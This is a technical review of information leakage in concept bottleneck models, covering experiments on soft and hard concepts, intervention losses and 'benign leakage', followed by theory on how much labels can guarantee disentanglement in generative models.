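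Lockhart and colleagues built a continuous version of the two-coin example from four clusters of points, one for each combination of concept and answer. Two clusters lie above the concept's boundary and two below it. The two clusters on each side have opposite answers and lie at different distances from the boundary. Hard concepts predicted the answer 50% of the time, while soft concepts predicted it 86% of the time.

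Moving a point parallel to the boundary doesn't change the output, so one soft concept reveals only one coordinate of the data, but several concepts together can reveal most of the data. Mahinpei and colleagues made a toy dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. Accuracy at predicting the answer was 74.5% from the true concepts, 95.9% from the predicted concepts and 99.3% from the two original features. The concept outputs were essentially a mildly distorted copy of the features. Accuracy fell to 89.5% when the researchers passed the outputs through $\sigma$, which they had left out at first. The amount of leakage therefore depends partly on technical choices unrelated to what the concepts mean.

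### Parity from digits that never appear

Mahinpei and colleagues then tested concepts whose labels could not help with the task. They removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. The model had to predict whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every image in the training and test sets. They used sequential training, so the parity labels did not influence the concept predictor.

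True labels that never vary can't beat a coin flip, which gives 50%. The model scored 69%.

It could do so because the concept outputs still varied from image to image, and this variation followed the images' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. An image's position along that direction had a correlation of −0.72 with the output for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the output for "is a 5". That position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

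Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with the digits 3 and 4, and got 67% from soft concepts and 50% from hard ones. When they put the missing digits back, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 5, with soft concepts at 64% and hard ones at 60%. Much of the original effect therefore came from the contrived data, though some leakage remained when the concepts had real examples.

### A missing concept, with and without a free dimension

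In practice, the labelled concepts are usually related to the answer but don't fully determine it. Mahinpei and colleagues studied this case with three independent numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The network's seven inputs were $\sin w + w$ and $\cos w + w$ for each number $w$, plus $x^2 + y^2 + z^2$. The concepts were whether $x$, $y$ and $z$ were positive, and the final answer was whether at least two of them were.

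They jointly trained three bottlenecks on 2,000 examples. The first had three nodes, labelled for $x$, $y$ and $z$. The second had two nodes, labelled for $x$ and $y$. The third had the same two labelled nodes and an unlabelled node that could encode $z$.

A model given only the signs of $x$ and $y$ can be right at most 75% of the time, with an AUC of 0.875. Half the time the two signs agree and determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the sign of $z$, and the model has to guess. (Mahinpei and colleagues give the ceiling as about 83%, but the predictor they trained on the true labels reached 75% and 0.875.) The two-node bottleneck was right more than 90% of the time and reached an AUC of 0.999. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this kind of surplus, measured in accuracy.

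Mahinpei and colleagues next tested the purity of each node by its AUC on each concept.

| Bottleneck | $x$ and $y$ nodes, on their own concepts | $x$ and $y$ nodes, on each other's concepts | $x$ and $y$ nodes, on the sign of $z$ | Third node, on the sign of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labelled nodes | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Two labelled nodes | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.74 | None |
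| Two labelled nodes and a free one | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

When $z$ had no node of its own, it leaked into the nodes for $x$ and $y$, which predicted it at about 0.75. The nodes still predicted each other's concepts at about 0.65 when all three were labelled, so the missing label accounts for only part of the contamination. Joint training probably accounts for much of the rest, since it rewards every node for carrying information about the answer, which depends on all three signs.

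Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a free node doesn't solve the problem, because it did not reliably take up $z$ and in some runs carried information about $x$ or $y$. The node's scores of 0.5 ± 0.2 on $x$ and 0.5 ± 0.3 on $y$ support the second reason. The first is less certain. No label determines which end of a free node should mean "positive", so in some runs the node may rank the examples backwards and score near 0. Its score on $z$ was 0.4 ± 0.4, as one would expect if it often tracked $z$ closely but in different directions. The labelled nodes' scores on $z$ also fell, from about 0.75 to about 0.69, so the free node may well have taken up some of the information that had leaked into them. But no one could have known before inspecting a model what its free node would contain.

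Almudévar and colleagues looked for the same effect in images. They estimated how much of the uncertainty about an unlabelled property disappears when one can read the bottleneck as well as the true concepts. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, the bottleneck removed 18% of the uncertainty about the unlabelled properties that they treated as relevant to the task, and 21% of the uncertainty about the orientation of the scene, which was not needed for the task. Leakage also occurred in photographs, but its extent varied widely. The bottleneck removed 18.5% of the uncertainty for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, but only 3.8% for the bird photographs and 1.4% for another set of animal photographs.

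### Decorrelated axes still leaked

If leakage mixes concepts together, one remedy is to force the dimensions apart. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, do this with a layer that transforms the representation $z$ in two steps:

$$z' = Q^{\top} W (z - \mu), \qquad W^{\top} W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

Whitening subtracts the average $\mu$ and multiplies by $W$, a matrix computed from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The matrix $Q$ then rotates the result so that examples of each labelled concept score as high as possible on that concept's axis. The rotation keeps the dimensions uncorrelated. Axes without an assigned concept are left free, but they are whitened too.

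In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the layer lowered scene-recognition accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average cosine between examples of different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05, so the concepts were almost at right angles. When the researchers added an ordinary concept loss instead, the average stayed at about 0.74.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a network to classify digits from 1 to 6 by whether they were less than 4. They aligned two of the layer's eight dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left "is a 3" without a label. In most runs only one of the two labelled dimensions learned its concept well, so they chose a run in which both had an AUC above 0.9 and which also met the other purity tests of Chen and colleagues. They trained a small network to recognise each of the three digits from one dimension at a time. It was more than 95% accurate for every digit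 from every dimension, including the six unlabelled ones. Always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, so the extra 12 points show that each dimension held information about all three digits.

They give two explanations. First, uncorrelated dimensions can still depend on each other nonlinearly, as $A$ and $A^2$ do. Second, each "dimension" in an image network is a grid of numbers that records how strongly a pattern appears at each place in the image. Chen and colleagues reduce each grid to a single number before they score its purity. That number can be specific to one concept even when the layout of the grid contains information about others.

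This is a real weakness when whitening takes place in the middle of a network, because later layers can use the whole grid. The test network is a less convincing example because its final layer received only one average from each grid, so much of the information behind the 95% never reached that layer.

### Why hard concepts help only partly

Rounding an output to 0 or 1 discards its distance from the boundary. This removes the leak completely in the two-coin example, and Lockhart and colleagues conclude that hard concepts prevent leakage altogether. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic because of an experiment with meaningless concepts.

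They took 500 training images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and drew random planes through the 784-dimensional space of pixel values. Each plane defined a "concept", true for the images on one side and false for those on the other. They then predicted parity, either from the true values of these concepts or from a concept predictor's soft outputs.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard concepts | Accuracy from soft concepts |
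|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A hard concept that matches its true label can't contain more information than the label, so by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition it doesn't leak. But ten yes-or-no labels can sort images into as many as 1,024 groups, so labels that are meaningless individually can together distinguish images well enough to predict their parity. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) counts this as leakage too, and tries to prevent it by restricting each class to concepts relevant to it. Under either definition, someone who saw 78% accuracy would be wrong to conclude that the concepts explained parity.

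Hard concepts can also reduce accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues had models predict the shape of an object in Shapes3D from concepts for its colour and size, which are nearly useless for predicting shape. The ordinary bottleneck was right every time, while a version with hard concepts was right 30% of the time, so almost all of the ordinary model's success depended on leakage. The loss is much smaller when the concepts cover the task. On the bird photographs, Park measured 67.5% accuracy for soft concepts and 67.3% for hard ones. Developers with an incomplete concept set therefore have the strongest reason to keep soft concepts, but are also the most exposed to leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage starts from this dilemma.

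### What a reader would wrongly conclude

The most obvious mistake is to conclude that a concept matters because its dimension is useful. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease. Its estimate of "increased tremors" may predict the diagnosis very well even if increased tremors and Parkinson's are only weakly correlated in the data. Similarly, someone who examined the digit model might conclude that odd and even numbers differ in how much they look like a 4.

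High accuracy is also misleading. In the toy dataset with two features, the true concepts would give 74.5% accuracy, but the bottleneck reaches 95.9%. This is so close to the 99.3% of an unrestricted network that the concepts seem to explain nearly everything.

The weights of the final predictor can be a poor measure of how much each concept matters. In the whitened network, the dimension for "is a 1" had a weight of 0.874 and the dimension for "is a 2" had 0.056, although the two digits matter equally to whether a number is less than 4. On the bird photographs, Margeloiu and colleagues compared how much each concept contributed to the predictions of different models. The contributions in the jointly trained model accounted for only 24% of the variation in those of a model that used true concepts, compared with 47% for the sequential model.

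Havasi and colleagues note that a supervisor can't tell whether a high concept value means that the concept is likely to be present or encodes something else. Correcting the value can then make the prediction worse. In the two-coin example, a final predictor might output "yes" for any value above 0.85 or below 0.15. If a supervisor sees 0.8, agrees that the concept is present and sets the value to 1, the output changes from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes". If supervisors confirmed the concept in every case, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

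Mahinpei and colleagues don't recommend discarding soft concepts, because a large gap between soft and hard accuracy is a useful warning that the concept set is wrong. They imagine a shop where acidic grapefruit and small apples sell but other grapefruit and apples don't. About half of each fruit sells, so the hard concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't help predict sales. If soft versions predict sales much better, an expert has a reason to look for differences within each type of fruit, and might replace the two concepts with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple", which predict sales perfectly without leakage.

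## The view that some leakage is necessary and can be kept harmless

Replacing "is an apple" with "is a small apple" works only if an expert can find the missing distinction and someone can label it in every example. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is rarely possible, because labels are expensive and developers can't list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Automatic methods, which use large pretrained models to propose and label concepts, tend to produce models less accurate than ordinary networks, so their concept sets must also be incomplete. Without leakage, a model with an incomplete concept set has to be inaccurate. He therefore wants researchers to control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

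An incomplete set of concepts lacks $I(Y; X \mid C)$, the information that the input $X$ gives about the answer $Y$ once the true concepts $C$ are known. For example, someone who knows only whether an animal has fur and four legs can't reliably identify a reptile, even if the photograph shows scales. Representing fur and legs more purely doesn't add the missing information about scales.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured how much accuracy bottlenecks lose on the bird photographs when they have fewer concepts. An ordinary jointly trained bottleneck identified 71.0% of the birds with all 112 concepts, but 56.5% with a random quarter of them. A hybrid bottleneck dropped only from 73.7% to 72.1%, so its free dimensions evidently made up for most of the missing labels. It is harder to determine whether a person can still read and correct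 the labelled concepts in such a model.

### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga uses the term benign leakage for extra information that makes a model more accurate without getting in the way of interventions. He divides the representation $\hat C_i$ of each concept into $\bar C_i$, the part that an intervention changes, and a residual part $R_i$. In a hybrid bottleneck, $\bar C_i$ is the labelled dimension, and the free dimensions act as a residual that all the concepts share. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions, where $R$ stands for all the residual parts together and the subscript $-i$ means "every concept except $i$":

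$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localization:}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the residual keeps all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. Someone who knew the true concepts could learn as much about the answer from the residual as from the whole input. Localization means that each concept's own information sits in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. Adding that part to the rest of the representation should provide as much new information about the answer as adding the true concept to the other true concepts.

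Suppose four equally common species differ in wing colour, which has labels, and beak shape, which doesn't. Each property carries one bit of information about the species. If the labelled dimension encodes wing colour and a free dimension encodes beak shape, the sufficiency and localization conditions both hold. If the free dimensions also encode wing colour, sufficiency still holds, but the labelled dimension adds no information beyond the free ones, so the left side of the localization condition falls from one bit to zero. The final predictor can then identify the species without using the labelled dimension, so correcting that dimension may not change the prediction.

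Real hybrids often behave like this. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, found that correcting concepts in hybrid bottlenecks had little effect on accuracy. A second copy of the concept could cause this, but so could a final predictor that doesn't use a concept stored where it should be. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for a model that is both accurate and correctable.

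### Training on corrected concepts

His proposed remedy is to train the model on the situation that an expert will later create. For each training example, the final predictor runs once as usual and once more after the true concept values have replaced the predicted ones. The free dimensions stay as they are. The task loss on this second run is the intervention loss:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

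Developers add this term to the usual objective with a weight $\lambda_{\text{int}}$. As the weight grows without limit, training approaches the independent scheme, in which the final predictor learns only from true concepts. The extra run adds little training time, about 10% in one of Espinosa Zarlenga's models.

He proves that lowering this loss promotes sufficiency. The lowest cross-entropy loss that any predictor can reach equals the uncertainty that remains about the answer given its inputs. Here the inputs are the true concepts and the residual, so the minimum is

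$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the minimum only by raising the second term, which is the information that the residual adds. That information can't exceed $I(Y; X \mid C)$. The proof assumes that the final predictor is flexible enough to reach the minimum, and that an intervention leaves the concepts and the residual cleanly separated. The second assumption holds automatically in a hybrid bottleneck.

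The proof doesn't rule out the second copy of wing colour, since a redundant copy doesn't change the minimum. For localization, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions before complicated ones. In the corrected run, the labelled dimension already holds the true wing colour, so the network can read it from there and use the free dimensions for beak shape. The encoder could also work out wing colour from the photograph again and store it in the free dimensions, but this takes more learning and gains nothing. He expects training to settle on the first solution but doesn't prove it.

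One experiment gives this view some support. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary bird classifier without a concept loss. He assigned 22 neurons near the output to 22 concepts, and in the corrected runs he set those neurons to the concepts' true values. After training, the neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them improved the model's accuracy.

The shared final predictor probably explains the alignment. During corrected runs, it learns to use a certain neuron as an indicator of, say, "black wings". In ordinary runs, the encoder can then reduce the task loss by giving that neuron the matching value. But the network did receive concept labels as inputs to the corrected runs, so the result shows only that labels can align a dimension without a concept loss. The alignment was also well below the roughly 94% that models with a concept loss reached on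 the same concepts.

### Twenty-two labelled concepts and 500 free dimensions

For his main experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly selected 7 of the 28 groups of bird attributes, which left 22 concepts for telling apart 200 species. He trained a hybrid bottleneck with those 22 labelled dimensions, 500 free ones and an intervention loss with a weight of 5. He compared it with an independently trained bottleneck without free dimensions, whose final predictor could not have learned to exploit leaked information.

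The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds and the independent model 47.6%. Their concept predictions were almost equally good, with average AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid's accuracy, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected.

He found similar trends on four other tasks, including one with only 9 of 85 animal attributes. For a scene-recognition task with 717 classes and about 20 images per class, he had to switch off a random 75% of the free neurons at each training step to stop the free dimensions from memorising the training images.

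The hybrid relies on mostly the same concepts as an independent model, which counts against an objection critics might raise, that it uses its concepts in a strange way. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each model's final predictor assigned to each species and found that the two models had an average of 4.31 in common. Two independent models trained from different random seeds shared about as many, 4.45. A hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01, though this is still far above the 0.05 or so expected from picking five of the hybrid's 522 dimensions at random.

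The overlap is good evidence that the intervention loss changes how the final predictor treats the concepts, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the predictions. Some similarity in the weights is expected, because the intervention loss trains the final predictor on true concepts, just as independent training does. The top five weights also don't measure how much of the answer depends on the concepts. A dimension's influence depends on the size of its values as well as its weight, so five hundred free dimensions with modest weights can together outweigh five concepts. They must do so often here, because the hybrid gets about 26 more birds in every hundred right than the concepts alone allowed.

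### Concept embeddings and random interventions

The intervention loss generalises an older idea. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two vectors instead of one number. The network computes both vectors from the image. One, $\hat c_i^+$, stands for the concept being present and the other, $\hat c_i^-$, for its being absent. The model mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat p_i$:

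$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\, \hat c_i^+ + (1 - \hat p_i)\, \hat c_i^-.$$

If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and an expert sees that the wings are white, the expert sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 and the final predictor receives $\hat c_i^+$ alone. That vector still depends on the image, so any additional information in it survives the correction. In an ordinary soft bottleneck, replacing 0.83 with 1 erases whatever else the 0.83 encoded. This difference matters when the concept set is very incomplete. On the task with nine animal attributes, ordinary jointly trained bottlenecks with the intervention loss started more accurate than independent ones but lost accuracy as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts.

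The vectors hold information about concepts that were not labeled during training. In one 2022 test, models learned from labels for 28 of the 112 bird concepts, and linear probes then predicted the other 84. The probes were right 94.3% of the time on the concept embeddings and 91.8% on a hybrid bottleneck of the same size.

Concept embedding models also rely on RandInt, which replaces each predicted probability with the true value 25% of the time during training, so the final predictor learns to use corrected concepts. Without RandInt, concept embedding models barely responded to corrections in the 22-concept task. But the method didn't transfer well to other designs. On a face-recognition task with an incomplete concept set, it made interventions on standard bottlenecks less effective. The 2022 team suggest that it acted there like random noise on the concepts, so the final predictor learned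 to rely on them less.

In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) identified two further weaknesses in RandInt. It penalises a wrong answer equally however much help the model has had, and it assumes that experts choose concepts at random. Their model learns which concept to ask about next, and its loss penalises errors more heavily after more corrections. The intervention loss is simpler than either method because it considers only the case in which an expert has corrected everything, and this simplicity turned out to be a weakness.

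### A correct concept that makes the answer worse

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can stop a model from responding to interventions. In the task with only 22 of the 112 concepts, this happened to large hybrids, concept embedding models without RandInt, and jointly trained bottlenecks with unbounded concept outputs. All of them responded when given the full set, though less than independent models did. Adding the intervention loss restored their response in the 22-concept task, so the models that most need leakage also need special training to keep it harmless.

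A few months later, Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which tested his own conditions. It proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still get much worse when someone corrects a concept.

The construction uses two independent coin flips, a labelled concept $C$ and an unlabelled factor $U$. With one constant set to 10, the correct answer is $Y = C + 10U$. The model predicts the concept wrongly 1% of the time. Its free dimension $Z$ stores 0 if $U$ matches the predicted concept and 1 if it differs. The final predictor recovers $U$ by comparing $Z$ with the labelled dimension.

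Suppose $C = 1$ and $U = 0$, so the answer is 1, but the model predicts $\hat C = 0$. The free dimension is 0, which indicates that $\hat C$ and $U$ match. The final predictor therefore computes $U$ as 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. If an expert corrects the concept to 1, the free dimension still indicates a match, so the final predictor computes $U$ as 1 and outputs 11, which is off by 10. Such corrections raise the mean squared error over all cases from 0.01 to 1.

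Yet the localization condition holds exactly, and the free dimension keeps 0.92 of the 1 bit required for sufficiency. The conditions compare amounts of information and don't restrict how the final predictor combines it. This supports Espinosa Zarlenga's caveat that no property of the representation can guarantee useful interventions, but it also makes "benign" a misleading name for the two conditions. The example is a weaker objection to his training method, because the intervention loss measures the error after correction. That error is 1 here and would be zero if the free dimension stored $U$ directly, so training with that loss would push the model away from this code.

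### When an expert corrects only some concepts

The intervention loss tests the model only after every labelled concept has been corrected, but an expert with dozens of concepts to check will probably correct only a few. To test the effect of partial correction, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 bird attributes, trained hybrids with 32 free dimensions on each set, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

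Without the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With it, the same corrections lowered the loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the model still did worse at some point than it did with no corrections.

To reduce this, they added a second term that penalises any single correction that raises the task loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big],$$

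where $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to be corrected. They blocked this term from changing the concept predictions, so that training could lower the penalty only by adjusting the free dimensions and the final predictor. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

The harm was smaller than these percentages suggest, because any increase in average loss above 0.00000001 counted as harmful. With the intervention loss alone, the worst point along the way raised the loss by 0.0054 on average, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 60% to about 59.7%. The loss may have risen more for individual photographs, since the measure averages over the whole test set.

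The benefits were just as small. A fall of 0.0019 after 50 correct answers from an expert means that a full set of corrections no longer harmed these models, but they hardly used it. The intervention loss also increased the squared error of the concept predictions by about 10%, an increase that didn't appear in the 22-concept experiment. Adding the second term removed about two thirds of it.

### Noisy images and missing explanations

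Espinosa Zarlenga's defence leaves out shortcut learning and distribution shift, where the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. He considers both legitimate concerns but regards them as problems of neural networks in general. However, his own earlier work suggests that leakage adds a further danger under distribution shift.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random specks to the bird photographs and then corrected every concept. An ordinary bottleneck reached 98.0% accuracy on both clean and noisy images, because its corrected concepts had the same values in both cases. One leaky model, which adds a bypass from the image to the answer, reached 88.1% on clean images but 50.3% on noisy ones, because the bypass still carried information from the corrupted image. To address this, the researchers built a model that reduces the influence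 of the leaked information when its concept predictions are uncertain, as they tend to be on noisy images. This helped considerably, though on incomplete tasks it didn't always restore the model's accuracy on clean images.

His defence of interpretability also depends on his choice of measures. He judges models by their concept accuracy, weights and response to interventions, because critics of leakage have used the same measures and, in his view, have not agreed on a testable definition of interpretability. But a soft bottleneck can predict a concept correctly every time and still leak the answer through the difference between an output of 0.9 and one of 0.8.

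A definition he helped write is less favourable to leaky models. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a person if the person, reasoning from the same inputs in their own terms, would reach the same results. They treat interpretability as a matter of degree. To make it practical to check, they require a set of concepts that preserves the information the input carries about the answer, $I(Y; C) \approx I(Y; X)$, so an incomplete concept set fails by definition.

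Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a model without leakage would explain no more and get more answers wrong. That is true for explaining why a bird belongs to its species, since 22 concepts can't do that in either model. It is less convincing for explaining why the model gave a particular answer. A bottleneck without free dimensions computes its answer from the concept predictions alone, so someone with those predictions and the weights can reproduce every answer, including the wrong ones. In the hybrid, that person would have names for only 22 of the 522 numbers behind each answer.

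## The view that labels settle only half of the arrangement

In that hybrid, labels determine what 22 of the 522 dimensions should represent, but not how the other 500 divide up everything else or what else changes when someone edits one of the 22. Theorists who study disentanglement have concluded that labels could guarantee only roughly half of this arrangement, even if a network fitted its training data perfectly. The rest depends on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of an architecture or training method that lead it to one solution when several fit the data equally well.

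### Why pictures alone don't identify the factors

Disentanglement researchers call the underlying properties that vary in the data factors. Suppose a heart's horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt 2}.$$

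The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard normals. One decoder could draw hearts from $x$ and $y$ and another from $u$ and $v$, and both would produce the same distribution of pictures. But changing $u$ alone moves the heart diagonally, which changes both $x$ and $y$. A method that uses only pictures has no basis for preferring the first decoder.

This is a simple case of the scrambling that Locatello and colleagues proved possible for any independent factors. The same approach works for factors that aren't normally distributed, because one can transform each factor to be normal, rotate as above, and then reverse the transformation.

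The theorem rules out unsupervised disentanglement only for methods without inductive biases, though people often shorten it to "unsupervised disentanglement is impossible". The biases have to suit both the model and the data. A network biased toward horizontal and vertical movement will use $x$ and $y$ rather than $u$ and $v$, but this helps only if the hearts vary that way.

The existing methods lacked dependable biases of this kind. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, with six settings for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and there was no apparent way to tell good models from bad ones without labels.

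The same ambiguity affects tools for interpreting large networks. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, can find very different concepts in the same data when only the random seed changes. Editing what is nominally the same concept then changes the network in different ways from one training run of the autoencoder to another.

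### What labels on one factor guarantee

Labels break some of these ties. To work out which ones, Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. Let $g$ be the decoder, and let $e^*$ be an imaginary instrument that perfectly measures the true factors in any picture. Its measurements of the labelled and unlabelled factors are $e^*_L$ and $e^*_U$. As before, $z_L$ and $z_F$ are the labelled and free dimensions, and a prime marks a newly drawn value.

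$$\text{Consistency:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_L(g(z_L, z_F)) - e^*_L(g(z_L, z_F')) \big\rVert^2 = 0$$

$$\text{Restrictiveness:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_U(g(z_L, z_F)) - e^*_U(g(z_L', z_F)) \big\rVert^2 = 0$$

The size dimension is consistent if the heart keeps its size when we hold the size number fixed and redraw the other nine numbers. It is restrictive if the heart keeps its colour and position when we redraw the size number and hold the other nine fixed. The dimension disentangles size if it is both consistent and restrictive.

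Under the complement rule, a group of dimensions is consistent exactly when the remaining dimensions are restrictive. If the free dimensions can't change size, they can change only colour and position. The labels on size therefore also guarantee that the free dimensions are restrictive.

| Change made | Effect on size (labelled) | Effect on colour and position (unlabelled) |
|---|---|---|
| To the labelled dimension | Changes it, as intended | No guarantee |
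| To the free dimensions | Guaranteed to have none | Changes them, as intended |

Shu and colleagues' Theorem 1 provides the guarantee in the bottom row. It assumes that every factor can be recovered from the picture and that the model has learned the joint distribution of pictures and labels exactly. For real pictures, the measured size always equals the label. If the decoder's pictures and size numbers have the same joint distribution, their measured size must also equal the size number, whatever the free dimensions contain.

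The theorem also covers weaker forms of supervision. Instead of labels, a developer can use pairs of pictures whose hearts are known to be the same size, or pairs marked to show which heart is larger.

A matching guarantee for the encoder ensures that changing the colour or position of a real heart won't change its size number. In this ideal case, the labelled dimension can't leak. The leaks that Mahinpei and colleagues found depend on predictions that don't match the labels exactly.

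### A perfect fit that changes the wrong factor

Theorem 2 concerns the empty guarantee in the table. It states that labels on some factors are not sufficient to make the labelled dimensions restrictive, and a small example is enough to see why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard normals, and let the decoder produce

$$s_1 = z_1, \qquad s_2 = z_2 \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z_1).$$

Here $s_1$ is the heart's size relative to the average, and $s_2$ is its colour on a scale from blue (negative) to red (positive). Only size has labels. Suppose that size and colour are also independent standard normals in the real data.

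The model fits these data perfectly. The size number equals the size label in every picture. For large hearts, colour is $z_2$. For small hearts it is $-z_2$, but a bell curve centred on zero looks the same after a flip, so small hearts also have the right mix of colours.

When $z_2$ stays at 0.5 and $z_1$ moves from 1 to −1, the size falls from 1 to −1, as it should, but the colour also changes from 0.5 to −0.5, so shrinking a reddish heart also turns it bluish.

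Shu and colleagues use normalised scores that compare such changes with those between two unrelated pictures. A score of 1 means the property holds perfectly. The sign-flip model scores 1 for consistency but 0 for restrictiveness, because redrawing the size number flips the colour half the time, which changes colour as much on average as picking a different heart.

The usual checks would not detect this fault. The size dimension equals the true size, so it has no leakage. The labelled and free dimensions are independent, so methods that penalise dependence between them would have nothing to correct. A probe on the free dimension alone could not distinguish red hearts from blue ones, although $z_1$ and $z_2$ together determine the colour exactly. Verghese and colleagues built their harmful correction on the same kind of code.

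A real decoder responds smoothly to its inputs, without the sudden jump at average size, but changing the labelled dimension can still change the unlabelled factors. Shu and colleagues require a continuous decoder, and their own counterexample has one. It has one labelled factor, an angle, and two unlabelled factors spread evenly over a disc. The decoder copies the angle correctly, but it also rotates the disc by that angle. A rotated disc looks the same, so the fit is again perfect. But if the free dimensions stay at (0.5, 0), turning the labelled dimension from 0 to 90 degrees moves the unlabelled factors from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5).

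### How to guarantee the other half

Shu and colleagues derive further rules for combining guarantees. If two groups of dimensions are each consistent, then so is their union. Suppose labels make the colour dimension and the position dimension each consistent. The two are then consistent as a group, so by the complement rule the size dimension is restrictive. Labelling every factor guarantees that every factor is disentangled, but labelling size alone doesn't guarantee this for any other factor.

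Training on pairs of pictures that differ only in size guarantees that the size dimension is restrictive, without any labels for colour or position. Size labels make the dimension consistent, so the two kinds of supervision together disentangle size. By another of the rules, it is also enough to train on one set of pairs that differ in size and colour and another set that differ in size and position, because size is the only difference common to both sets.

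This is easy with computer-drawn hearts but hard with photographs, because nobody can photograph the same bird with different wings and everything else unchanged. Shu and colleagues tested their rules on standard image sets, mostly drawings or photographs of toy-like objects, where such pairs are easy to find because the factors are known. Supervision aimed at a property usually produced the highest score for that property. In the one setting where it didn't, they traced the failure to a training choice that had kept the model from matching the data.

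### Why trained networks often do better than the guarantee

Shu and colleagues measured consistency and restrictiveness in 864 models trained on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes. The two properties were strongly correlated, even though the supervision for each model targeted only one property of one factor. If labels guarantee only consistency, one might instead expect restrictiveness to vary freely among models with labels on a single factor.

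The supervision did not guarantee this, so they attribute it to inductive bias, but they leave open which bias. They also suspect that it has misled other researchers, who labelled one factor, saw that the factor came out disentangled, and credited the labels.

The correlation is encouraging for anyone who labels only a few dimensions, but Shapes3D is an easy test. It contains every combination of its six factors equally often, so no factor predicts another. Failures also occur in real training runs. Shu and colleagues found one model from Locatello and colleagues' unsupervised study in which a dimension always determined the object's colour but also changed its shape. In another model, a dimension changed only the object's colour, but the resulting colour depended on the other dimensions as well.

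*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) offers one candidate for the missing bias, based on a study of variational autoencoders. In a standard variational autoencoder, the encoder gives each dimension a range of likely values that is independent of the others. Earlier theoretical work showed that this independence encourages the dimensions to act on the picture in orthogonal directions, meaning that the pixel changes caused by one dimension have a dot product of zero with those caused by another.

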